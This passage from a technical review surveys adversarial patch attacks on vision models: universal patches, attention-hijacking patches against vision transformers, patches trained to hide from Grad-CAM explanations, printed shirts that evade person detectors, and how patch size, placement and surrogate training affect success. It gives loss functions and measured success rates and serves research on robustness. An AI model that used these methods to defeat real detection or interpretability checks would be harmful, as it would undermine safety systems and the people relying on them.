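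Success also varied a lot with the target class and the class of the photograph. On photographs of bananas, the "baseball" patch gave its target class an average probability of 98%, while the "volcano" patch averaged 6%. Karmon and colleagues guess that a small patch can imitate an object with a distinctive local texture more easily than one recognized by its overall shape. On photographs of academic gowns, even the "baseball" patch averaged only 18%, and none of the other 13 patches exceeded 2%.

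### One label for a whole scene

Brown and colleagues attribute their patch's success to how the classification task is set up. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn to find the most "salient" item. The patch determines the label, they argue, because it is much more salient than any real object. The same explanation appears in *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a paper on defences that describes the success of patches as proof that networks give too much priority to salient local features.

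A patch can change the label a classifier gives an image without hiding the object in it, as long as it gives another class a higher logit. The classifier turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. These always add up to 1, so raising one class's logit lowers the probability of every other class. In an invented example, a photograph gives "banana" a logit of 10 and the other 999 classes a logit of 0, so the probability of "banana" is about 96%. If a patch raises the logit of "toaster" to 15 and changes nothing else, "toaster" gets about 99% and "banana" drops below 1%, even though the logit of "banana" is still 10.

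Image classifiers also usually put no limit on how much one small region can add to a score. ResNet-50, for instance, averages its features over a 7×7 grid of positions before classifying, so a large enough response at a few positions can outweigh all the others.

"Salient" is harder to define. If it just means that the patch determines the label, calling the patch salient only restates that the attack works. The toaster photograph makes the term somewhat more informative, since it shows that the patch is stronger evidence for a toaster than a real toaster of the same size. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, ran the same kind of control with many target classes. They shrank real photographs of the target class to patch size and pasted them into other images. The average probability of the target class was 0.24%.

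Karmon and colleagues point out that many of their trained patches contain fur, eyes or beaks and look somewhat like miniature versions of the target. Training seems to pack the cues to which the network responds most strongly into a small space, more densely than they occur in real objects.

### Two tests of salience that disagree

Karmon and colleagues doubted that the patch stands out to the network, and used gradients to test this. They took images that a patch had caused the network to misclassify and adjusted all the pixels, step by step, to undo the error. In one version they pushed the image toward its original class, and in the other, away from the target class. They added up the size of the changes at each pixel, found the 42×42 window where the pixels changed most, and checked whether it overlapped the patch.

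Karmon and colleagues found that the top-ranked window rarely overlapped the patch. When they ranked windows by their single largest change, the top one overlapped the patch in 0.4% to 0.7% of cases. When they ranked by total change, it did so in about 0.1% of cases for patches with unrestricted pixel values and about 5% for patches with legal values. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 3% of the time. In one example, where the network misclassified a sports car as an iPod, the corrections strengthened the front of the car and left the patch almost unchanged. They conclude that a patch can be "quite stealthy".

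Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, got the opposite result with Grad-CAM, a popular method for showing which parts of an image led to a label. Grad-CAM takes the responses $A^k_{ij}$ of each filter $k$ at each position $(i,j)$ in a late layer of the network and computes

$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad G_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{ij}\Big).$$

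The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how much filter $k$ raises the score $y^c$ of class $c$ ($Z$ is a normalising constant). The heatmap $G$ is high wherever filters that favour the class respond strongly. Subramanya and colleagues put a patch covering 8.2% of the image area in the top left corner of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, 76% of the heatmap for the target class fell inside the patch.

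The two tests measure different things. The gradient test finds the pixels where a small change would do most to correct the label, and these may not be the pixels that caused the error. Strengthening the car is one way to restore the label "sports car", just as raising the banana's score would be in the example above. Gradients inside the patch may also be small, even when the attack pushes away from the target class, because training has already adjusted the patch's pixels to raise the target's score, and gradients are close to zero near a maximum. Grad-CAM multiplies the gradient by the strength of the response, so it gives a high value to a region that responds strongly.

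That might seem to settle the matter in favour of salience, but Subramanya and colleagues went on to train patches that hide from Grad-CAM. They added a penalty to the loss for any part of the heatmap that falls inside the patch:

$$\min_z\ \ell_{ce}(\tilde x;\,t)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\big(\hat G^{t}(\tilde x)\odot m\big)_{ij}.$$

Here $z$ is the patch, $\tilde x$ is the image with the patch in it, $\ell_{ce}(\tilde x;t)$ is low when the network outputs the target class $t$, $\hat G^t$ is the heatmap for that class, scaled to sum to 1, and $m$ is the mask. The share of the heatmap inside the patch fell from 76% to 6.8%, below the share for a uniform heatmap. The patches still produced the target class on 78% of images, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary patches.

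Only the pixels in the patch had changed, so the patch must have caused the new label. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM doesn't reliably show the cause of a decision. An attack can therefore succeed without the heatmap highlighting the patch, even though ordinary training tends to produce patches that are highlighted. The researchers computed their patches separately for each image, but they also describe a universal version.

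### Attention in vision transformers

Vision transformers offer a more specific mechanism, because they compute explicitly how much each part of the image draws on every other part. The network represents each tile of the image as a list of numbers, called a token. From each token it computes a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key and uses the results to mix the values:

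$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1. With 197 tokens and equal scores, every token gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one key's score rises by 10, its weight becomes about 99%. An attacker who controls one tile can try to give it a key that matches every query. If this works, nearly all the information that reaches the other tokens comes from the patch.

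*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) reports that in trained transformers, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, far from the first. No ordinary key is then especially close to the queries, so an attacker can make one key the best match for most of them by moving it toward their cluster. Trained networks also amplify small changes in a token much more than untrained ones do. In the first layer of one transformer, ViT-B, the largest amplification factor of the matrix that compares queries with keys rose from 0.8 before training to 61 after.

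Ordinary attacks make poor use of this weakness. When one attention weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, the softmax is nearly flat, so a small change to the input hardly affects the weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. As a result, the attacker's optimiser does little to change the weights. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss that directly raises the patch's scores before the softmax.

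The test used a 16×16-pixel patch in the top left corner, which fills exactly one tile. The table shows the remaining accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. DeiT is a family of vision transformers trained with a different recipe. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with no attention mechanism to attack.

| Network | No attack | Ordinary loss | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (smallest) | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
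| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 11.7% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | – |

The patch covers 0.5% of the image, and all four transformers were far more vulnerable to it than ResNet-50 was. The attention term helps a lot on ViT-B, a little on DeiT-B and not at all on ViT-T, where the ordinary loss already fools the network almost every time. A better optimiser with the ordinary loss also closes much of the gap. When Lovisotto and colleagues added momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, accuracy on ViT-B fell to 3.1% without the attention term. Patches trained this way may still divert attention, as a conventional patch did in work by Gu and colleagues that Lovisotto and colleagues cite.

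*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack from about the same time. The attack picks the tile that receives the most attention from the other tiles in the fifth layer, then optimises its pixels to cause an error and to attract still more attention. Here, too, attention played a smaller part than the design of the attack suggests. On DeiT-B, the ordinary loss alone reduced accuracy to 22.1%. Adding the attention loss reduced it to 19.0%, but only after the conflicting parts of the gradients were removed. When the two losses were simply added together, accuracy was 63.5%. Picking the tile at random instead of by attention weakened the attack by less than three percentage points.

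Which model was more robust depended on the strength of the change. When no pixel value in the tile could move by more than 8 on the scale of 255, a small transformer, DeiT-S, kept 66.8% accuracy and the convolutional network ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. With no limit, DeiT-S kept only 6.3% and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. Earlier studies had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but they had mostly used faint changes. A patch makes an extreme change to a small area, which is the kind of change attention is weak against.

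Both attacks are white-box and compute a new patch for every image, so they don't show that one universal patch can capture a transformer's attention on most images. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) reports a universal version of *Patch-Fool* against the image-captioning model BLIP. The attack replaces seven of an image's 577 tiles with fixed content and produces a chosen caption in 94% to 96% of cases. This evidence is preliminary because the paper is a preprint, its test sets have only 50 images, and the attack is spread over several tiles.

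### Effects far from the patch

Brown and colleagues predicted from the salience explanation that an object detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster and that the patch would not affect the rest of the picture. A detector draws a box around every object it finds and labels each one separately, so objects don't compete for a single label.

Lovisotto and colleagues showed that a patch can do a great deal of damage elsewhere in the image. They attacked DETR, a detector that passes the output of a convolutional network through a transformer, aiming to make it miss objects. They put a patch near the top left corner and excluded from the scoring any box that lay mostly within the patch. On clean images, one version of DETR had a mean average precision (the standard score for detectors) of 54.4. A patch that covered less than 0.64% of the image reduced this to 31.8 with the ordinary loss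 and to 2.1 with the attention term.

They also trained patches only to divert attention in the transformer's first layer, with no term in the loss for missed objects. In nine of 12 combinations of detector and patch size, these patches harmed detection more than patches trained directly to make the detector miss objects. This is the best evidence that diverting attention can be enough to override the rest of an image, at least in this kind of network.

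It shows that a patch can override the rest of the image not only by competing for a single label but also, in a network with attention, by changing how the network represents distant objects. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, which was about a toaster patch made for classifiers.

### Patches as a tool for interpretability

If a patch concentrates the cues that a network associates with a class, looking at the patch should reveal something about the network. Ordinary patches are hard to interpret because they are full of fine, noisy texture. Casper and colleagues get clearer ones by optimising the internal values of an image generator, BigGAN, instead of the pixels. The generator turns those values into a patch. Training otherwise follows Brown and colleagues, including the average over images, transformations and locations, but adds a penalty that discourages fine-grained patterns.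 Optional further terms make the patch look realistic and unlike the target class.

These patches also still work to some extent when printed. Casper and colleagues made 100 of them, printed the ten with the highest target probability, and photographed each next to nine household objects. The average probability of the target class was 31%, but it varied greatly between photographs.

A person's interpretation of a patch is only a guess about how the network works, so researchers test it with real objects. They trained patches to make ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies, and the patches contained brightly coloured circles. This suggested that the network treats a bee with coloured balls nearby as a fly. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network's prediction changed from "bee", with a probability of 55%, to "fly", with 97%. Patches that made the network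 mistake Indian elephants for African ones led them to try pasting in a blue object, which also caused the mistake.

The technique can also expose biases. Patches for the class "bikini" showed that the network associates the class with a particular type of skin.

Casper and colleagues also optimised images to look as much like a fly as possible to the network, with no bee in the picture. These images contained little that resembled the traffic light in the bee-to-fly patches. Patches that turn traffic lights into flies also looked different from those that turn bees into flies. The most effective content therefore depends partly on what surrounds the patch, so a patch doesn't simply drown out the image. However, each of these patches only had to work on one class of photographs, and a patch that has to work on any photograph can rely much less on its surroundings.

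The evidence for the method is a proof of concept. A person has to spot the motif and choose an object to match it, and Casper and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten attempts for most pairs of classes. The examples they show are the six out of 50 photographs on which the pasted object raised the target class's probability most, so we can't tell from them how often adding a traffic light to a photograph of a bee causes it to be classified as a fly.

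## How patch size and placement change the success rate

Training determines what a patch looks like, but the attacker chooses its size and position. Either choice can change the success rate by tens of percentage points.

### How much of the image a patch has to cover

Karmon and colleagues read Brown and colleagues' results as showing that a white-box patch must cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of cases, and that a disguised patch must cover about 35%. In a 224×224 image, 10% is a square with sides of about 71 pixels, and 35% is a square with sides of about 133 pixels, which is large enough to be noticeable despite the disguise.

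A larger patch helps because it needs a much weaker response per pixel. ResNet-50 averages its features over a 7×7 grid, so each position contributes 1/49 of the average. To raise the average response of some feature by 1, a patch that fills five positions, roughly 10% of the image, has to raise the response by about 10 at each, while a patch that fills only one has to raise it by 49. This calculation is simplified, because a patch also affects the positions next to it.

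The area needed also depends on what the patch has to do. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues changes only 0.1% of the image, but it only has to work on one photograph, and any wrong label counts as a success. The table compares attacks with different requirements, but they target different networks, so the comparison is only rough.

| Attack | Share of image | What the changed pixels have to do | Success |
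|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, Su and colleagues | 0.1% | Cause any error on one image | Most images |
| One image, one location, Karmon and colleagues | 2% | Produce a chosen class on one image | 91% |
| Universal, Karmon and colleagues | 2% | Produce a chosen class on any image, at any location | 89% |
| White-box, Brown and colleagues | About 10% | The same, and tolerate rotation and resizing | About 90% |
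| White-box and disguised, Brown and colleagues | About 35% | The same, and resemble a given pattern | About 90% |

The two rows for Karmon and colleagues cover patches whose pixel values may fall outside the legal range. How much less often universal patches succeed than patches made for one image depends on how success is counted. The difference is small in these rows, but when the network had to give the target class a probability of at least 90%, the rate was 79% for patches made for one image and 43% for universal ones.

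In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), Rao, Stutz and Schiele also found universal patches much less effective than patches computed for each image. They attacked a small network on the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10 with 8×8 patches, which cover 6.25% of the image. The network misclassified every test image when they computed a new patch for each one, and 74.8% of them when they used a universal patch aimed at one class. Both figures include the roughly 10% of images that the network already misclassified without a patch. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the per-image attack got 33 attempts at each image.

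Making a model predict a chosen class (a targeted attack) is usually harder than causing any error (an untargeted attack), and the gap is largest for small patches. Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, tested both kinds of attack at several patch sizes. When randomly placed patches covered 1% of an ImageNet photograph, the untargeted attack succeeded 91.6% of the time and the targeted attack 79.3%. At 10% of the area, both rates were above 99%. On traffic signs, with patches covering 2% of the area, the untargeted rate was 59.4% and the targeted rate 44.1%.

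Li and Ji's results on faces show the opposite, with success rates of 58.8% for the untargeted attack and 71.7% for the targeted one at 2% of the area. This is odd, because a patch that makes the network mistake one person for another has also caused an error. The untargeted optimisation may have done poorly, or the targeted count may include photographs of the target himself, who was one of only ten people in the dataset. Li and Ji used a single target class per dataset, so their targeted rates might be quite different with other targets.

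Patches also succeed less often when the attacker can't control their exact position. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) trained universal patches to stop the object detector YOLOv3 from finding anything in an image. A patch trained at the centre of the image had a success rate of 95% there, but moving it by as little as one pixel reduced this to around 18%. Training the patch at random positions instead gave a rate of 72.1%, and giving each image in a training batch its own random position raised this slightly, to 73.5%. Patches trained at random positions are therefore about 20 points less successful than a patch placed exactly where it was trained, but they work much better than that patch does when it is moved.

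To prepare the patch for printing, Pavlitskaya and colleagues also varied its colour, brightness, angle and size during training. This reduced the average rate to 56.1%.

Fooling an unfamiliar model probably requires an even larger patch. Brown and colleagues, for example, could fool a phone app only with a large patch.

### Size against object detectors

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also measured how success depends on size, with patches from 20×20 to 140×140 pixels in images of 416×416. They count success differently from most studies of classifiers. For each of $N$ images, they count the objects that YOLOv3 finds with the adversarial patch in place, $n_{\text{adv}}$, and with a plain white patch of the same size in the same place, $n_{\text{white}}$:

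$$\text{ASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{n_{\text{adv},i}}{n_{\text{white},i}}\Big).$$

If the detector finds eight objects with the white patch and two with the adversarial one, the image scores 0.75. Objects that the patch merely covers are missing from both counts, so they don't add to the attack's score. Other plain colours gave about the same results as white.

Patches smaller than 60×60 pixels, about 2% of the image, never reached a success rate of 50%. At 100×100 pixels, or 5.78% of the image, the rate was over 90%, and larger patches did only slightly better. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from just eight test images. Even with the whole validation set of 5,000 images, repeating the training with a different random seed changed the rate by up to 3.75%.

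Niederhut (2023) argues in *Area is all you need* that attacks on person detectors have improved mainly because the patches have grown. To test this, he trained one patch at 30% of the size of the box around a person and another at 20%. He printed each on two T-shirts, once at 35×25 cm and once at 25×19 cm, which is a little over half the area. A volunteer wore each shirt in a video of about six seconds, shot from two metres away. He measured success as the share of frames in which the detector YOLOv2 found no person.

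| Size in training | Size on the shirt | Frames with no person found | Average confidence in "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 43% | 0.33 |
| Large | Small | 22% | 0.50 |
| Small | Small | 2% | 0.64 |
| Small | Large | 0% | 0.70 |
| Checkerboard (control) | – | 0% | 0.83 |

Halving the printed area of the patch trained at the large size halved its success rate. But training size mattered more than printed size. The patch trained large and printed small did far better than the one trained small and printed large, even though it covered about half as much fabric. Niederhut suggests that useful gradients may be hard to find when training very small patches, which would make the patch trained small weak at any printed size.

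This explanation may be right, but he trained only one patch at each size, so one of them could have turned out badly by chance. The roughly 200 frames per shirt also show the same person on the same pavement within a few seconds, so they are much weaker evidence than 200 separate photographs would be.

Niederhut then enlarged the attack to cover a whole shirt with a repeating pattern. He tiled one small square across all the clothing in the training images and optimised the square for the combined effect of its copies. On the printed shirt, each copy measured 8×8 cm, and YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 89% of frames. This is consistent with a larger area making the attack more successful, but he also trained the pattern differently from the earlier patches.

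Covering more fabric isn't enough to make a patch work. He also printed three published designs, two of them across the whole shirt, and none hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in a single frame. He had copied the designs from screenshots of the papers, and he suspects that the published images had been shrunk and lost detail. The earlier results he lists show no clear trend with size. In physical tests against YOLOv2, a patch on part of a shirt had a 63% success rate, compared with 50% for a design that covered a whole shirt.

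The success rate also depends on the number of pixels. When Niederhut shrank the video frames of his tiled shirt to half their width and height, the success rate dropped from 89% to 79%. At a quarter, it dropped to 7%, although the pattern still covered the same share of the wearer. A printed patch may therefore fail at a distance even when it covers much of the object.

### The same patch in thousands of places

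A patch trained at random positions still works better in some parts of an image than in others. Karmon and colleagues moved their 14 universal patches across each of 100 test images in steps of two pixels. On average, the target class reached a probability of at least 90% at 83% of positions, and the original label disappeared at 97%. When they put the patches only in the bottom right corner, the target class reached that probability on 43% of images. They don't explain the difference, but the full set of positions includes some where the patch covers the main object, so the corner may be an unusually weak spot.

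Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, turned this kind of sweep into a public dataset called PatchMap. They took ten existing universal patches, each made for a different target class, and pasted them without retraining into ImageNet validation images. They tested each patch at three sizes (50×50, 25×25 and 10×10 pixels), at positions two pixels apart, and recorded ResNet-50's label and confidence. They counted only images that the network classified correctly without the patch, and a test was a success if the label changed.

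For two of the patches, they report the share of images that the patch fooled from at least one position.

| Patch size | Share of a 224×224 image | "Plate" patch | "Guitar" patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50×50 | 5.0% | 84% | 94% |
| 25×25 | 1.2% | 79% | 82% |
| 10×10 | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

These rates are high partly because each image gives the patch thousands of chances. If an attack works with probability $r$ at each of $n$ unrelated positions, it works somewhere with probability

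$$1-(1-r)^n .$$

If a patch has a 1% chance of working at each of 100 positions, the chance that at least one works is 63%. Neighbouring positions in a real image aren't independent, so the formula doesn't apply directly to PatchMap, but the effect is the same. To find the right spot, an attacker would have to try thousands of positions on the same image and check the network's answer each time, so the 69% for a 10×10 patch doesn't mean that a tiny sticker will usually succeed.

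The 50×50 "Plate" patch fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random, less than half its rate at the best position. Placement also affects which patch works best. "Guitar" beat "Plate" by ten points when each was in its best position, but at random positions it fooled 32% of images, seven points fewer than "Plate".

Kimhi and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a good position without querying the network under attack. They use a segmentation model, which estimates for every pixel what kind of object it belongs to. Let $g(x)_b$ be the map of probabilities that each pixel is background. The rule computes the probability that each pixel belongs to some object and then slides the patch's outline, $M$, over the image to find where it covers the largest total:

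$$S=1-g(x)_b,\qquad (k^\star,\ell^\star)=\arg\max_{k,\ell}\ \sum_{i,j}\big(S\odot \mathrm{Shift}_{k,\ell}(M)\big)_{ij}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Shift}_{k,\ell}(M)$ is the outline centred at position $(k,\ell)$, and the sum adds up the object probabilities inside it. The patch goes where it covers as much as possible of what the segmentation model identifies as an object. Kimhi and colleagues compare this placement with a random position and with a fixed rule that picks the best of four preset offsets from the centre. The table shows the results for the 50×50 "Plate" patch.

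| Network | Random | Fixed | Guided by segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% |

On ResNet-50, guided placement gains seven points over random placement, only about a sixth of the 45 points that the best position would gain. One reason may be that the segmentation model was trained on PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 kinds of object, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The model probably labels many of the things in these photographs as background. Kimhi and colleagues also found that the most damaging positions usually lie on the object, but that covering many other parts of it causes smaller drops in confidence.

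Adversarial training on images with faint perturbations gave the network little protection against the large "Plate" patch. Guided placement still raised the success rate against this network, from 36% to 39% for "Plate", from 24% to 30% for the 50×50 "Guitar" patch, and from 21% to 26% for a "typewriter keyboard" patch. The training helped more against small patches. At random positions, a 25×25-pixel "Plate" patch fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 19% of images and the adversarially trained one on 11%.

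### Checking PatchMap's figures

Kimhi and colleagues report that a 10×10 patch fooled ResNet-18 on 27% of images with guided placement, compared with 18% with random placement. The patch covers 0.2% of the image (100 of 50,176 pixels), not barely 2% as they write, so the effect is larger for a patch of that size than their description suggests.

They also overstate the average gain from guided placement. They put it at eight points over random placement on the four ordinary networks, but the gains in the table above are seven, six, seven and six. Across all their patches, sizes and networks, the gain ranges from two to seven points. Their figure of 13 points over fixed placement is correct for the 50×50 "Plate" patch, but fixed placement is a weak baseline because it did worse than random placement in almost every test.

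The size of the sweep is also unclear. Trying ten patches at three sizes in every position that fits, on all 50,000 validation images, would take about 15 billion tests. Kimhi and colleagues report 110 million in their description of the dataset and over 150 million in the abstract, about 1% of the total at most. They attribute the reduction to processing images in batches and skipping positions outside the frame, but batching doesn't reduce the number of tests, and the 15 billion already excludes those positions. The best-position rates may therefore come from a small subset of the images or positions.

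### Covering the object or fooling the network

A more serious gap in PatchMap is that Kimhi and colleagues didn't test a plain grey square. A patch on top of an object can cause an error just by hiding it, so a grey square would probably also do more damage on the object than beside it. They chose their placement rule because they expected covering the pixels that identify an object to hurt the classifier. Without a grey square for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 46% is due to the adversarial pattern and how much to the covered pixels. The same goes for the 84%, since a grey square would also have thousands of chances to land in the worst spot.

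Some attacks use covering alone. *PatchAttack* (2020) describes one that places plain grey rectangles on an image, choosing two opposite corners for each. It learns by trial and error to maximise

$$\ln(1-y)-\frac{A}{\sigma^2},$$

where $y$ is the probability of the correct class, $A$ is the total area of the rectangles, and $\sigma$ sets how heavily the area counts against the attack. There is no pattern to optimise, so any success comes from the size and position of the rectangles.

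PatchMap's data could help show whether the errors come from a patch's pattern or from the patch covering part of the image. Each patch was designed to produce a particular class, and the dataset contains the network's label for every position. If most of the errors on images with the "Plate" patch are "plate", the pattern is responsible, while wrong labels scattered over many classes are more likely caused by covering. A plain patch at the same positions would still be a better control, because a pattern can also cause errors unrelated to its target class.

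Other studies do separate the two effects, as Pavlitskaya and colleagues do with white patches. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (Wang and Wang, 2023) uses a stricter test. Its patches start as ordinary pictures, such as logos, and each pixel may move only a limited amount from its starting value. An attack counts as a success only if the network classifies the image correctly with the original picture pasted in and incorrectly with the altered picture in the same place. Covering part of the image can't explain such an error, because both pictures cover the same pixels.

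Wang and Wang's attack still succeeded on over 90% of images for each of four networks when it changed pixel values by up to 16 out of 255 and used a relative patch size of 0.3. They don't make clear whether 0.3 refers to the patch's side or its area, so the patch could cover either 9% or 30% of the image. They made each patch for a single image, so their results can't be compared directly with the 35% for Brown and colleagues' disguised universal patch.

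Another way to limit covering is to keep the patch away from the object. Karmon and colleagues put patches in corners in their single-image tests, and Rao and colleagues never let a patch touch the central 10×10 pixels of a 32×32 image. Rao and colleagues also attacked a network they had trained on images with randomly placed patches of random content, which gave it practice at recognizing partly covered objects. On CIFAR-10, patches at random positions still made it wrong on 99.7% of images, so covering clearly wasn't the main cause there. On German traffic signs, this training reduced the error from 95.4% to 69.2%. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from covering, although a network that has learned to rely less on any one region would also resist adversarial patterns better.

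### Choosing the position and the pattern together

Every patch in PatchMap has a fixed pattern. An attacker who can compute a new pattern for each image can tailor the pattern to its position or choose a position that suits the pattern.

The simplest way to find a good position is to move the patch during training. Rao and colleagues start with random content at a random position. They repeatedly adjust the patch's pixels to increase the network's loss, then try moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. They keep the move that increases the loss most, or leave the patch where it is if none does. Checking four directions means running the network five times per step instead of once. A faster version tries a single random direction.

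The search added little on ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the network already misclassified 99.9% of images with the patch near the top left corner and 100% with it anywhere else. When Rao and colleagues mapped the final positions of successful patches, they found that nearly every allowed position could cause an error.

On traffic signs, the error depended heavily on the patch's position. It was 12.5% with the patch near the top left corner, 95.4% at random positions, and 98.8% after the step-by-step search. However, each image's result is the worst of 33 attempts, and each attempt in the random condition started at a new position, so that condition was already a search over 33 positions. It accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the step-by-step moves added about three points.

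Li and Ji instead use a second network that produces both the pattern and the position in one pass over the image. An encoder turns the image into a list of features, from which one decoder computes the patch's pixels and another computes its coordinates. A patch normally moves by whole pixels, so the loss jumps from one position to the next and provides no gradient for training the coordinates. Li and Ji therefore allow fractional positions and compute each pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. A tiny shift then changes the image only slightly, so the attacker can train the coordinates in the same way as the pixels.

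To see what the choice of position adds, they compared it with the same method at random positions. These are the untargeted success rates.

| Share of image covered | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, random position | 35.1% | 59.4% | 86.3% | 93.5% |
| Traffic signs, learned position | 39.6% | 64.1% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| Faces, random position | 35.4% | 58.8% | 82.7% | 96.5% |
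| Faces, learned position | 46.3% | 76.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, random position | 91.6% | 93.5% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet photographs, learned position | 96.3% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Learning the patch's position helps most when the patch is neither very weak nor strong enough to work almost anywhere. On faces, it adds 17.6 points when the patch covers 2% of the area but only three at 10%. For a small patch, doubling the area helps more than learning the position, at least on faces and traffic signs. On faces, going from 1% to 2% at random positions adds 23 points, while learning the position of the 1% patch adds 11.

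The table also shows how much the required size depends on the task. A patch covering 1% of an ImageNet photograph succeeds about as often as one covering 10% of a traffic sign image. The sign images measure only 32×32 pixels, so 1% is a 3×3 square, while on ImageNet it is 23×23. The number of pixels the attacker can set probably matters, as well as the share of the image they cover.

Li and Ji also compared their joint method with an earlier two-stage attack, which slides a plain grey square over the image to find the position where it does the most damage, then optimises the pattern there. With patches covering 2% of a face, the two-stage attack succeeded on 64.5% of images, compared with 76.4% for the joint method. On ImageNet, the difference was less than two percentage points. Li and Ji point out that the most damaging position for a grey square may not be the best one for a trained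 pattern.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, explain why placement matters so much for faces. In tests on 1,000 face images, the patterns tended to resemble the part of the face where they were trained. A patch near an eye looked like an eye of a different shape, and one on an eyebrow changed the eyebrow's outline. When they moved a finished patch around the face, it worked only in a small area near its original position, and the network's confidence in the wrong identity dropped as the patch moved away. An attacker who chooses the pattern first therefore has little choice of position.

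Their own attack is black-box, so they can't compute gradients on the network under attack. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program makes choices partly at random, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts toward choices that score well. Optimising thousands of pixel values in this way would take far too many queries, so the program controls only a handful of numbers:

1. It picks a position that doesn't cover the eyes, nose or other key features, a weight for each of several face-recognition networks that the attacker owns, and a step size.
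2. The attacker computes a patch for that position by following the gradients of her own networks, mixed according to the weights.
3. She submits the image to the real system and uses its answer as the score.
4. The program updates its preferences and tries again until the attack works.

At best, the attack succeeded on 96.65% of faces with an average of 11 queries. This success rate depends on the whole method, including the choice of weights, so it doesn't measure the effect of position alone. The attack starts from scratch for every face, as do the searches of Rao and colleagues. None of these joint methods produces a universal patch that an attacker could print once and use on any image.

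An attacker who pastes a printed patch by hand may care less about finding the best position than about surviving a bad one. Wang and Wang therefore reverse the search. At every training step they look within ten pixels of the current position for the place where the patch works worst, and improve it there:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{|i'-i|\le 10,\ |j'-j|\le 10} J\big(x+_{i',j'}\delta,\ y\big).$$

Here $x+_{i',j'}\delta$ is the image with patch $\delta$ pasted at $(i',j')$, and $J$ is high when the network fails to output the correct label $y$. To save time, they search each axis separately in steps of five pixels. Although each search covers only a small neighbourhood, with the settings described above the patches caused errors at nearly 100% of positions on VGG-16 and at around 80% on three other networks. Unlike the main success rate, this measure does not control for the patch covering part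 of the image. It counts every wrong label, including any that pasting the unaltered picture in the same place would have caused.

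## Whether image patches work on models and tasks they were not trained on

A patch that works at almost every position in an image may still fail on a network it was not trained on. Attackers who don't know which model a car or camera uses have to train the patch on models of their own, called surrogates. The real system may also perform a different task from the surrogates, such as finding every pedestrian in a street or moving a robot's arm.

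### Training a patch to transfer

The usual approach is to train on several surrogates at once, as Brown and colleagues did when they tested a patch on a network they had left out of training. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb E_{A\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathcal L(x_j\oplus A\delta,\ y_t;\ \theta_m)\Big].$$

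Here $\delta$ is the patch, $A$ is a random rotation and shift, and $\oplus$ pastes the result into training image $x_j$. The loss $\mathcal L$ is low when the surrogate with parameters $\theta_m$ outputs the target class $y_t$. A pattern that exploits a feature peculiar to one surrogate lowers only one of the $M$ terms, so training favours patterns that affect all the surrogates. Whether these patterns affect another network depends on what that network has in common with the surrogates.

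The random transformations may also help the patch transfer, because a pattern that has to work at many angles and positions can't depend on exact alignment with one network's filters.

Some attackers target a network's internal features instead of its final output. Two networks may produce different outputs but still represent textures and objects in similar ways. In the simplest version, the attacker looks for the patch that maximises

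$$\mathbb E_{x}\,\big\|\phi(x\oplus\delta)-\phi(x)\big\|,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the surrogate's internal representation of image $x$. This loss needs no labels, so it also suits systems that output sentences or movements.

### Ten patches and 127 networks

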